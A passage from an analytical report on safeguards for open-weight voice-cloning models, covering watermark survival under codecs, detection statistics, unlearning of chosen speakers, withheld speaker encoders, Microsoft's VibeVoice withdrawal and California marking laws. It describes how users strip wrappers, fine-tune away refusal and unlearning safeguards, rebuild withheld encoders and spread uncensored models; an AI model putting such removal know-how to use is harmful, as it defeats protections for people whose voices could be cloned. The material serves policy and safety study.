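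*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports a larger test on 2,000 speech clips. After heavy MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, the detectors found AudioSeal in 100% of clips and WavMark in 96.7%. Both rates were much lower after the clips were processed with neural codecs, which rebuild speech from a compact description and may leave out the faint signal that carries the mark.

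Training a watermark against neural codecs doesn't fully protect it from them. Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, tested four methods on speech, music and environmental sounds. Neural compression caused the most trouble, even for methods trained on it. This matters for honest users too, because people routinely use neural codecs and noise-removal software to store, send and clean up audio, as Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note in *CRAW*. Their own watermark withstands both better, partly because it includes spare bits that let the detector correct errors.

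The choice of codecs in training also affects how well a watermark survives compression. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that training with two low-bitrate codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising resistance to codecs not used in training.

*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports mixed results on whether a mark made during generation outlasts one added afterwards. The table shows how often detectors found three marks in speech from Moshi, a conversational voice model, after eight passes through the same codec. Redwing, the paper's own method, and KGW, a token-choosing method first developed for text, both work during generation, while AudioSeal marks the finished audio.

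| Codec, eight passes | Redwing | KGW | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 24 kHz | 64.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| DAC, 44.1 kHz | 94.8% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Opus, 24 kilobits per second | 90.7% | 57.8% | 76.3% |
| MP3, 64 kilobits per second | 93.5% | 53.2% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits per second | 94.3% | 73.8% | 100% |

AudioSeal does best with four of the five codecs. Its weakest result is with Opus, which many internet calling and messaging services use. All five codecs preserve the waveform closely, which favours a mark added to the waveform, so the table doesn't show how AudioSeal would perform with rougher compression.

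A watermark is harder to preserve in a phone call than in a music file, because calling systems may use a narrow range of frequencies and compress it heavily. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a mark for detecting voice scams on smartphones. Its detector found 93% of marks in clean audio, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked clips. It did almost as well after MP3 compression or added noise, but found only 1% of marks after AAC compression. In tests with four codecs for internet calls, the mark survived at higher quality settings but weakened sharply under aggressive compression. A watermark that survives on a podcast site may therefore be lost in a phone call, where a fraudster is most likely to use a cloned voice.

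Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone adds noise and room echo. Echo alone reduced detection in *Ultrasound Watermark* from 93% to 80%, and Özer and colleagues found that it seriously affected some methods. The mark in *SSTMark* (2026) remains detectable when the noise is as loud as the speech, but several other watermarks do better on clean audio. A developer who expects people to use her model in quiet studios might reasonably choose one of those.

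How well a watermark survives can also depend on the speaker. *AudioMarkBench* (2024), the first systematic benchmark of audio watermarks, found that under some kinds of damage the marks survived better for one sex than the other, and better in some languages than in others. Anyone who adapts an English model to Bangla should therefore test the watermark again in Bangla. None of the three methods in the benchmark was reliably secure against deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark.

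### What a missing mark means

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 voice clips, of which 1,000 are synthetic. Half of the synthetic clips come from systems that add a watermark, and the platform's detectors find 90% of those marks. The platform therefore flags 450 clips. Of the 9,550 clips it does not flag, 550 (5.8%) are synthetic.

Before the check, a randomly chosen clip had a 10% chance of being synthetic. Finding no watermark reduces that chance to 5.8%, which is too small a reduction to call the clip genuine. A better detector wouldn't help much, because 500 of the 550 missed synthetic clips never had a watermark. Even if the detector found every watermark, 5% of the unflagged clips would still be synthetic.

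A positive result is much stronger evidence, but only if the detector seldom makes false alarms. The example so far assumes none. If the detector flagged 4.3% of unmarked clips, as PerTh's did in the small test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, it would also flag about 390 of the 9,000 genuine recordings. Nearly half of the flagged clips would then be genuine.

The platform also needs a detector for each kind of watermark. Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a general detector in *VoxWatermark*, using a collection of ten watermarking methods and about 126,500 hours of audio. When trained on six methods and tested on three others, it found only 9% of the marked clips in one test set and 31% in the other. A platform could run ten separate detectors, but if each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag almost 10% of unmarked clips.

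### Uses for a mark that people can lose

Honest users have the least reason to remove a watermark. A podcast producer who uses synthetic speech to correct words in an interview can leave the watermark in so that another broadcaster can later tell which words she changed. If someone accuses her of hiding the edit, she can point to the watermark. Companies can also use watermarks to meet some legal duties to mark synthetic audio.

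Watermarks also help detect careless misuse. A teenager who clones a teacher's voice as a joke may post the file unedited. If the bundle's developer has published her detector, the school can use it to support the teacher's statement that the recording is fake. The watermark identifies the bundle rather than the teenager. A radio station that runs the bundle on its own server can trace a recording to a journalist by giving each one a different payload and checking it against the usage log.

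Watermarks help platforms mainly because a fast detector can check every upload, so the platform can label likely synthetic speech without waiting for a complaint. If the detector is wrong, a label is easier to correct than a deletion. A moderator should look for other evidence before making a more serious decision, such as closing an account. Automatic checks will mostly catch clips that nobody has tried to disguise, which leaves moderators more time for the others.

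## Whether users can remove safeguards added after release

Someone who downloads the example bundle can delete the consent gate, the watermark code and the usage log and still have a working voice-cloning model.

1. The user holds a complete working copy of the model.
2. The licence lets her change the copy and run the result.
3. The model can generate speech without the safeguard.

If all three are true, she can generate speech without the safeguard and without breaching the licence. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI models in general in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They think filters can be very valuable to release alongside an open-weight model, but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the weakness of such external safeguards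 as one reason the risks of open-weight models are "fundamentally challenging" to manage.

The licence premise matters mainly to people who obey licences. The other two premises determine whether a safeguard can stop a fraudster, and whether they hold depends on where the safeguard is.

| Place of the safeguard | Does the user hold a complete working copy? | Can the model generate speech without the safeguard? | Can the user remove it? |
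|---|---|---|---|
| Code around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audio output | Yes | Yes, because the speech exists before the program marks it | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Not as they stand, because the same numbers produce the speech and the safeguard | Only by changing the weights, which may be costly |
| A withheld part | No | Yes, but without what the missing part does | Only if she can obtain or build a replacement |
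| Server | No | Yes, but only the operator can make it do so | No |

All the safeguards in the example bundle are in the code or at the audio output, where the argument holds in full. Encrypting the weights so that they work only after a consent check would not make the check necessary. The program has to decrypt the weights on the user's machine, so she would still have everything she needs to run the model without the check. Casper and colleagues discuss locking a model to secure hardware that runs only certified copies, but they expect this to be useful in niche applications at best because it requires highly specialised equipment.

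### Four ways a safeguard can fail to bind

A programmer can leave out a safeguard without meaning any harm. Someone who rewrites the inference code for a faster chip will carry over the parts that generate speech and may never look at the consent gate. People who use the new version won't notice that the gate is missing, because the model sounds the same.

Users can also alter a safeguard, often to improve it. Hugging Face invites people to copy and adapt its consent-gate code for their own projects. One reader added support for more languages, using a language model on his own computer to write the consent sentences and XTTS v2 to clone voices. Changes like these make the gate useful to more people, but they can also weaken it. For example, if the speech recogniser makes more mistakes in a new language, a developer may accept looser matches so that honest speakers can pass. The next user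 still sees a consent gate and has no reason to suspect it is less strict than the original.

A safeguard can also fail without being modified if someone gives it false input, such as a consent sentence generated by another cloning model. This can defeat a safeguard that runs on a server too, although the operator can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

Finally, a user can ignore the bundle and download the unwrapped original from Alibaba. Even if nobody could delete, weaken or fool the developer's wrapper, a fraudster could still clone the podcast guest's voice with Alibaba's model, which has the same weights and is outside her control. The same problem affects a hosted service whose model can also be downloaded, as ZONOS2 can.

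Only Alibaba could have closed this route, by building a safeguard into the model before first releasing it. Even that would have had a limited effect, because the fraudster could use VoxCPM2 instead. How well a safeguard protects the guest therefore depends partly on whether the fraudster can get a less protected model that is good enough for the fraud.

The original model is a weaker substitute for a downstream version when the downstream developer has improved the model itself. For example, someone who wants convincing Bangla speech has a good reason to prefer the BanglaBox team's version of Chatterbox. If the team had trained a safeguard into the same weights, people who wanted the better Bangla would have received the safeguard too. A wrapper would not have this advantage, because users could take the improved weights without it.

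### Safeguards in the weights of text models

Researchers have mostly used large language models, which generate text, to study whether safeguards trained into a model's weights last. Developers usually add these safeguards by training a finished model to refuse certain requests or to lose certain knowledge (called unlearning). Someone who has the weights can undo this with further training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, when attacked by outside testers.

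In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The stricter version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents used in the last phase and let some back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

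The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. They also kept their safeguard after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working under the same training. Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in its safeguards and could therefore destroy one without noticing.

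Later results point the same way, with exceptions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, and reports that this is ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Such multiples are hard to compare between papers because, as *TamperBench* (2026) found, researchers have used different attacks and measures. It introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight language models.

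Filtering had less effect in a large commercial release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on unfiltered data and 33.3% for the previous model. Hacking probably relies so much on general programming skill that a company can't filter out hacking skill without losing programming skill too. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap among the field's open questions.

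O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to do 100 steps can cheaply continue. They expect good training material to be harder to get, and note that the biology dataset and its companion sets cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models also answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

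### Making a speech model unable to copy chosen speakers

A voice-cloning model copies the voice in a reference clip that the user supplies, so leaving the podcast guest's recordings out of the training data does little to protect her. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for broader tendencies, such as using toxic language. Copying whatever voice is in a clip is a general skill that a model learns from thousands of other speakers.

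Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained their own copy of Voicebox, Meta's voice-cloning model, on about 50,000 hours of English audiobooks and chose ten of the speakers whose voices it should no longer copy. They measured how closely the generated speech resembled the person in the reference clip. On this measure, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09. The original model scored 0.708 for the ten speakers. A model trained from scratch without their recordings still scored 0.687.

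The team then developed a form of unlearning that uses the original model as a teacher. When this model receives text but no reference clip, it speaks in a random voice. The team trained a second copy to do the same whenever the clip came from one of the ten speakers, but to still copy everyone else. This took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model. The score for the ten speakers fell to 0.169, while the score for other people fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked for a speaker who was not in the training data, and it had little effect on the copying of people who merely sounded like one of the ten.

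In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) later applied the method to another model, F5-TTS, with less encouraging results. After 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, the score for the protected speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, and the model had become noticeably worse at copying everyone else. A simpler method from Kim's team lowered the protected speakers' score to 0.106 but left the model barely able to copy anyone.

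| Model and treatment | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Voicebox, trained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Voicebox, after unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| The same, retrained on 15 minutes per protected speaker | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| The same, retrained on 1 minute per protected speaker | 0.162 | 0.226 |
| F5-TTS, original | 0.657 | 0.678 |
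| F5-TTS, after the same kind of unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| F5-TTS, with Lee and colleagues' own method | 0.477 | 0.678 |

The two rows on retraining come from Kim and colleagues' test of whether an attacker could undo the unlearning. With one minute of audio per speaker, the attempt failed. With 15 minutes, the model copied the ten speakers slightly better than the original had, but lost much of its ability to copy other people. The team correctly conclude that the attacker has built a new model for those speakers rather than restored the original, but a fraudster who wants one particular voice doesn't need the others. The podcast guest has already published an hour of speech, which is more than enough. The bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for in biology doesn't exist for people who speak in public. The result is more reassuring for someone whose only public recording is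 a short voicemail greeting.

Lee and colleagues' own method needs no training and only one recording of each person who opts out. While the model generates speech, a program estimates which part of the network's internal activity represents that person's identity and subtracts it. New people are easy to add, and the model copies everyone else exactly as before. But the protection is in the inference code, so users can remove it like any other wrapper. The system also relies on a stored list of voices to refuse. A developer who included that list in a download would give every user voice embeddings from people who had asked for more privacy.

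Unlearning suits a company that hosts a model and occasionally receives a request from an actor or a politician. It is a poor replacement for a consent gate because it protects only people who have come forward and supplied recordings, while a consent gate refuses to clone the voice of anyone who hasn't agreed. If someone opts out after an open release, only later versions will protect them, and users can keep the version they already have.

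Filtering training data is hard to undo because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned. A watermark trained into the weights is a learned behaviour, and ordinary speech without one is plentiful, so an attacker trying to remove it probably faces no comparable shortage of material. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence that a trained-in watermark would last, though it should still outlast one that a separate program adds.

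### The case for defaults and friction

Although the three premises show that a user can remove a safeguard added after release, there are good reasons to expect that many users will leave it in place.

Most people who use software never edit its code or change many of its settings. A teacher who makes audio worksheets with Chatterbox has no reason to remove the watermark and may not know it exists. App developers are more able to remove it, but they have deadlines and would gain nothing obvious by taking out a component that works. One developer's decision can set the default for thousands of users. If the developer keeps the watermark, everyone who uses the app, including the few who might misuse it, produces marked speech.

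Safeguards can also spread through fine-tunes. The BanglaBox team and SceneWorks both kept Chatterbox's watermark, although neither had to. A developer who includes a safeguard early may therefore influence many later models without having legal or technical control over them.

Small obstacles matter most against impulsive misuse. A teenager who wants to clone a classmate's voice may give up if the program requires her to read a sentence aloud. He could find another tool, but that takes time, and he will have learned from the prompt that he needs her permission. Organised fraudsters will make the effort to get around a safeguard, but stopping casual misuse still spares some people harm and leaves schools and police with fewer cases.

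This is a strong argument against the view that removable safeguards are worthless. Its main weakness is that once one person has removed the safeguards, others can download the result as easily as any other model. Thousands of people download such copies of text models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of language models with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 redistributions of them. It also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which the most active 5% of producers accounted for 60% of such models.

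*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 language models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, so even a small share of models can reach many people. The small share is weak evidence that users leave safeguards in place, because many of the other models may never have had any, and a count of repositories misses everyone who removes them privately.

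No published study appears to measure how many copies of a speech model keep a safeguard that came with it. Casper and colleagues explain that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track because nobody runs them centrally. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which model descends from which, but this wouldn't reveal whether someone had removed a wrapper, because the weights are the same with or without it. A researcher could instead count how many public projects based on Chatterbox still run its watermark. This would be a useful start, but it would leave out private copies, where deliberate misuse is more likely.

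Without figures on how often users remove each safeguard, it is still reasonable to expect some safeguards to last longer than others. An inaudible watermark barely affects honest users, but a consent gate interrupts their work every time they clone a new voice. Some will look for a version without the gate for legitimate reasons, and any version they publish will be available to everyone else.

Upstream developers also have the advantage of setting the default. Resemble AI put its watermark in Chatterbox itself, so users got the watermark unless they took the trouble to avoid it. The example bundle has to compete with a better-known original that has no gate, watermark or log. Casual users will choose whichever is easier to find and install. If the downstream developer offers a simple installer and a clear interface, while the original requires some knowledge of Python, some of the people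 who would not bother to edit code will choose her version because it takes less effort.

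## Holding back part of a model, and withdrawing one after release

An upstream developer can also withhold part of a model, such as the speaker encoder, or withdraw it after release. If Alibaba had never published the speaker encoder of Qwen3-TTS, nobody outside the company would have a copy to run or share. Because the Apache licence is irrevocable, it would still cover every existing copy if Alibaba deleted the encoder today.

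Withdrawing a model after release affects only people who have no copy and don't find one elsewhere, whereas withholding part of a model affects everyone until someone leaks or rebuilds that part or the developer publishes it.

### Kyutai's missing encoder

Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, released Kyutai TTS in July 2025. The model has 1.8 billion parameters and generates speech in English and French. Kyutai's staff create a voice for it by running a ten-second recording through a separate speaker encoder, which produces an embedding that the main model uses as it generates speech. Kyutai published the main model and a library of ready-made embeddings but withheld the encoder, so that people's voices "are only cloned consensually".

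Someone who downloads Kyutai TTS can choose any voice in the library but can't add a new one. The instructions for Kyutai's own developers name the script that makes new voice embeddings, but the script needs weights that only Kyutai has.

Kyutai considered a watermark and decided against it. It says that users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off, and that in its early experiments, passing audio through Mimi, its own neural codec, removed every watermark that existing speech models used. Withholding the encoder avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what users do with the code or the audio.

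An outsider could still try to train a replacement for the withheld encoder, using recordings paired with their embeddings. Kyutai's library provides some of these pairs, and anyone who has the model can make more by feeding it altered embeddings and saving the speech that comes out. The replacement might copy voices less well than the original. Building it also takes skills that a teenager with a grudge is unlikely to have, though the teenager could download a good one once someone else had posted it.

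The library doesn't fully meet the aim of consensual cloning. Some of its voices come from speech datasets compiled for research, whose speakers may never have considered cloning. It also includes Charles de Gaulle's voice, taken from a recording of his wartime appeal to the French. The note beside that file covers only copyright and says that a recording from 1940 is probably in the public domain.

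### Donating a voice, and taking it back

Kyutai set up the Unmute Voice Donation Project for people who wanted more voices. Each volunteer recorded a sample and read random sentences aloud, and Kyutai checked that the same person was speaking in both recordings. Between June 2025 and February 2026, the project received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed verification. Kyutai published these under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up rights in a work as far as the law allows.

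The route Kyutai advertised for adding a voice to Kyutai TTS required much broader consent than cloning needs, because it involved giving the voice to everyone. A woman who is losing her speech may want the model to talk to her family in her voice, but this route would also give her voice to people who would use it in advertisements. Because the published dataset contains recordings as well as embeddings, those people could also put her voice into Qwen3-TTS or any other cloning model.

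In its privacy policy, Kyutai warns volunteers that some users may make their voices say things they never said, and that it will have "very limited means" of enforcing its rules. Volunteers could agree to be included in the public dataset, to the training of Kyutai's models, or to both.

Suppose a student donates her voice to Kyutai in 2025, hears it in an advertisement for online betting two years later, and withdraws her consent. Kyutai promises to delete her recording and embedding from its own database and from the datasets it has published, but says it can't guarantee that people who already have them will stop using them. Its acceptable-use policy requires users of the dataset to check regularly for updates so that they notice withdrawals, but a betting company that got the file from someone else's copy may never have seen that policy.

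In the project's terms of use, Kyutai (2025) takes a "perpetual" licence from the volunteer and says that anyone may use her voice for any purpose "without restriction", subject to the acceptable-use policy. CC0 has no way to attach such a policy to the file. Kyutai also promises less in the terms than in its privacy policy, since the terms mention deletion from its databases and future releases, but not from datasets already published. European data protection law lets the volunteer withdraw her consent whatever licence she granted, so Kyutai should follow the broader promise in the privacy policy. Neither document commits Kyutai to retraining a model that has already learned from her voice.

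A volunteer who lent Kyutai her voice can't recall existing copies of her recordings, just as a company can't recall copies of a model it withdraws. She can still pursue users she manages to identify. Kyutai could have limited the damage by publishing just the embeddings, which work only with Kyutai TTS, and withholding the recordings, which work with any voice-cloning program.

### Kyutai's later models

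Kyutai did not keep to its policy. By September 2025 it had published a smaller English model that clones a voice by continuing a recording of it, so a user needs only a clip. Kyutai trained this model on public datasets so that researchers could compare methods fairly. On Kyutai's measure of similarity to the original speaker, it scored 74.9%, against 80.9% for the main model. Kyutai reasoned that existing models such as CSM, from the American company Sesame, already copied voices about as well, and that "it thus seems safe to open source it".

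Pocket TTS followed in January 2026. It has only 100 million parameters, needs no graphics card, and generates speech on a MacBook Air about six times as fast as a person would speak. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, anyone who runs it on their own machine can clone a voice from any audio sample. On the page for *Pocket TTS*, Kyutai requires users to share their contact details and accept a list of prohibited uses before they can access the files. The list includes cloning without "explicit and lawful consent".

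The acceptance page is a weaker barrier than a missing encoder, because everyone who gets past it receives the complete model and may redistribute the weights under their CC BY 4.0 licence. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* is a copy of the English cloning weights. OpenEnsemble calls it a "non-gated mirror" and made it so that its users can install the model without visiting Kyutai's page. OpenEnsemble credits Kyutai and repeats the ban on cloning without consent, but doesn't ask users who they are.

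Kyutai also offers a second version of Pocket TTS that has no voice cloning and no acceptance page. In early 2026, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection listed 35,800 downloads for this version and 32,600 for the full one. Some people may have chosen it only to avoid the acceptance page, but the figures suggest that a good share of users can do their work with preset voices and lose little when cloning is withheld.

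### VibeVoice-Realtime and Voxtral TTS

Microsoft used the same method as Kyutai in VibeVoice-Realtime, a small model for live speech released on 3 December 2025. The voices come only as embeddings. According to the model card, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company removed the acoustic tokenizer, the network that turns recordings into the model's internal format, to stop users from making their own embeddings. Users who need a different voice have to ask Microsoft's team, which can then find out whose voice it is before helping. Microsoft also added an audible disclaimer and a watermark.

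But Microsoft had already published larger VibeVoice models that summer, with the acoustic tokenizer included. The technical descriptions of the old and new tokenizers match closely. If Microsoft reused the network, someone could take the missing half from an earlier download and try to fit it to the new model. Even if that failed, the earlier models can clone voices by themselves. Withholding part of a model works much better when the developer does it from the first release.

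Mistral left out a similar part when it released the weights of Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The company had said the model could imitate a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that the public files lack the encoder for reference audio, so trying to clone a voice produces an error. Users get 20 preset voices instead.

Kyutai and Microsoft both said they were trying to prevent misuse. On its model page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral tells people who want to customise a voice to visit AI Studio, the company's own platform. That is at least as consistent with selling cloning as with preventing its abuse. Whatever the motive, a person with only the public files cannot readily clone a new voice.

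### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice-TTS

Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS under the MIT licence in the summer of 2025 and then took much of it down. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers, and it copies each voice from a reference clip. The dates come from the news log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) and from the log that volunteers keep in *VibeVoice* (2025), a community copy of the code.

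| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft releases VibeVoice-TTS |
| 26 August | The weights of a larger version, VibeVoice-7B, become available |
| 4 September | Microsoft removes the code repository and the 7B weights, and volunteers post a backup the same day |
| 5 September | Microsoft restores the repository without the code and publishes a statement |
| 6 September | The volunteers announce that they will add code for training and fine-tuning |
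| 3 December | Microsoft releases VibeVoice-Realtime, without the means to add voices |

Microsoft said in its statement that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't say how many people or what they had done. At first, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer can be confident of that when strangers run the model on their own computers. In the later version of the statement, Microsoft dropped the condition and said only that it had removed the code.

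In the ten days between the release and the removal, other people copied everything, and the MIT licence allowed them to republish it. The volunteers soon went further than Microsoft by promising training code that would let users adapt the model to new voices and languages.

Most of what Microsoft removed was still easy to find in the summer of 2026. In August, a community account called VibeVoice offered the 7B model with a ready-made example of voice cloning. The page repeated Microsoft's list of safeguards, including a log of requests to detect abuse, but Microsoft receives no requests from people who run the copy on their own computers. Another copy, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, restores the missing code. It exists so that the studio's software can download the models automatically, and users of that software may never learn that Microsoft withdrew anything.

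Microsoft left up the weights of the smaller VibeVoice-1.5B, and its Hugging Face collection, *VibeVoice*, still listed them in July 2026, with 35,100 downloads. Someone can therefore get the weights from Microsoft and the code from the volunteers.

Still, the withdrawal meant that newcomers could no longer get working code from a Microsoft page, and those who looked elsewhere had to decide whether to trust a stranger's copy. Some casual users probably gave up or chose another model. Microsoft also stopped helping people to use a tool that it knew some of them were misusing, which is a reasonable aim for a company even if the misuse continues. The clearest change was in Microsoft's next speech-generation release, where it withheld the cloning part instead of relying on a statement of intended use. Judging by downloads, this did the company little harm. The same July listing showed 649,000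 downloads for VibeVoice-Realtime, more than 18 times as many as for the 1.5B model, though the Realtime model's small size and speed must explain part of the difference.

### Voxtral 3

A company can avoid both problems by publishing no weights at all. Mistral did this on 20 October 2026 with Voxtral 3, a set of four models for recognising and generating speech. Most customers will use the models through Mistral's servers. According to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), customers can also run them on their own infrastructure, but must arrange this with Mistral's sales team.

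The simplest explanation for the closed weights is that Mistral wants people to pay for them, and it would be a mistake to count withholding them as a safety measure. In the summary and highlights of its announcement, *Voxtral 3*, Mistral promotes accuracy, natural speech and customers' control over their own data, but doesn't mention misuse. Control over data is a reason for a hospital to run the model itself, but it doesn't explain why Mistral would keep the weights private. Mistral was also selling better cloning than before, having used the launch to introduce Pro Voice, a service that reproduces a person's voice and speaking style from 30 minutes of audio.

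The decision still gives Mistral the control over misuse that any hosted service has. Mistral has less control over customers who run the models themselves, and relies mostly on its contracts with them. In January 2024 an employee of one of its early customers leaked a Mistral language model, and within days thousands of people could download it.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the extra harm that one release makes possible, given what people can already get. The argument is that if a fraudster can already clone a voice with Qwen3-TTS, withholding another model's encoder protects nobody, because he will use Qwen3-TTS instead. Kyutai relied on this argument when it released its smaller model. Honest users, at least, switch this easily. When Mistral offered the public no download in October 2026, Bartlett told readers who wanted a voice assistant at home to use Qwen3-TTS.

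Kyutai's own results depend heavily on the comparison. When Kyutai launched Kyutai TTS, it tested several models on 15 news articles in each language and measured the share of words each model got wrong.

| Model | Could the public download the cloning part? | English similarity | English word errors | French similarity | French word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS | No | 77.1% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 3.3% |
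| CSM | Yes | 82.5% | 5.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chatterbox | Yes | 70.3% | 5.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dia | Yes | 69.7% | 4.2% | 61.1% | 14.7% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | No | 57.4% | 3.1% | 63.8% | 2.8% |

In English, CSM already copied voices more closely than the model whose encoder Kyutai withheld. The reasoning Kyutai later applied to its small model would therefore have justified publishing that encoder, at least for English. In French, the only downloadable rival in the table copied voices much less closely and got about one word in seven wrong, so withholding the encoder probably made French speakers safer. However, the table leaves out XTTS v2, which had offered French cloning since 2023, so the gap may have been smaller.

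Similarity scores also don't measure some differences that matter to a fraudster. Kyutai TTS can start speaking 220 milliseconds after it receives the first piece of text, which is fast enough for a live conversation. Pocket TTS can clone voices on an ordinary laptop. So a new model can add risk even if it sounds no better than the old ones. But once several free models are good enough to fool someone over a poor phone line, a model that copies voices more closely adds little risk.

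Supporters of withholding can also argue that it gains time. About six months passed between the releases of Kyutai TTS and Pocket TTS. In that time, a bank could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a family could agree on a password for emergency calls. But the delay helps only if people use it, and CSM was already available for English when the delay began. Nobody appears to have measured whether banks or families did anything differently.

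The case for norms is stronger, because every developer can make the marginal-risk argument in turn. Kyutai pointed to CSM, and the next laboratory can point to Kyutai. Each release may add only a little risk, but together they create the supply of free cloning tools that each developer cites to show its own model is harmless. Between July 2025 and March 2026, Kyutai, Microsoft and Mistral each left a cloning part out of a public release, which looked like the start of a common practice. But even Kyutai didn't keep to it, and Alibaba and Zyphra published complete cloning models. Withholding protects few people if most developers ignore the norm, but it at least doesn't make it harder for others to withhold too.

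Supporters of this argument seldom mention that if free alternatives make one more cloning model nearly harmless, honest users also have little need for it, since they can use those alternatives. Low marginal risk therefore isn't enough to justify a release. The developer should be able to name something the new model adds for honest users, such as better support for a language that the others handle badly, and then ask whether fraudsters who work in that language gain as much.

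Better evidence could settle much of this. Researchers could play voice clones from each free model, in each language, over a phone line to people who know the speaker, and record which models fool them. Police could record which programs they find on the computers of arrested fraudsters. If nearly all the fraudsters used whichever free model was easiest to install, one developer withholding a model would make little difference. If fraud in a language rose soon after the first good cloning model for that language appeared, withholding that model would have been worthwhile.

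Microsoft could provide some of the evidence by publishing how many cases of misuse it found before 4 September 2025 and how many it has learned of since. If the number held steady, people had switched from the original to the copies. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the same people might have moved to Chatterbox or Qwen3-TTS, where Microsoft would not see them.

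## Legal duties on those who publish, host and pass on speech models

Microsoft and Kyutai decided for themselves how much of their speech models to publish. Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required many suppliers of speech generators to mark the audio their systems produce. The marking rules don't require a consent gate. They apply to synthetic speech in general, so they cover Soprano, which can't clone voices, as well as VoxCPM2, which can.

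### SB 942 and the duty to revoke

The California Legislature passed its first marking law, the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942), in 2024. It applied to any "covered provider", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each provider had to put a latent disclosure (machine-readable information about where content came from) in the images, video and audio its system created. The disclosure had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It also had to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that was technically feasible.

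The legislature expected that providers would license their systems to others who might switch the disclosure off, so it made providers require by contract that licensees keep it working. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled the disclosure, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. State and local government lawyers could sue a provider for $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

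A licensor that uses Apache 2.0 can't carry out a duty to revoke the licence, because the grant is irrevocable. If Alibaba had come under the Act and learned that a particular company had removed a watermark from Qwen3-TTS, it could have told the company that its licence was over, but the company could have continued to rely on it. The contract duty posed a similar problem, because Apache 2.0 lets licensees change any part of the model. Alibaba could have avoided both problems only by choosing a different licence before the release.

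Few publishers faced this conflict at first. The software blog The Build estimated that the Act's threshold limited it to perhaps a dozen companies. The Act also did not apply until 2 August 2026, having been postponed from January.

### AB 853 and the sites that host models

AB 853, a 2025 law, made the postponement and also created a duty for hosts. From 1 January 2027, a website or application that offers the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the disclosures the Act requires. The rule has no size threshold, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

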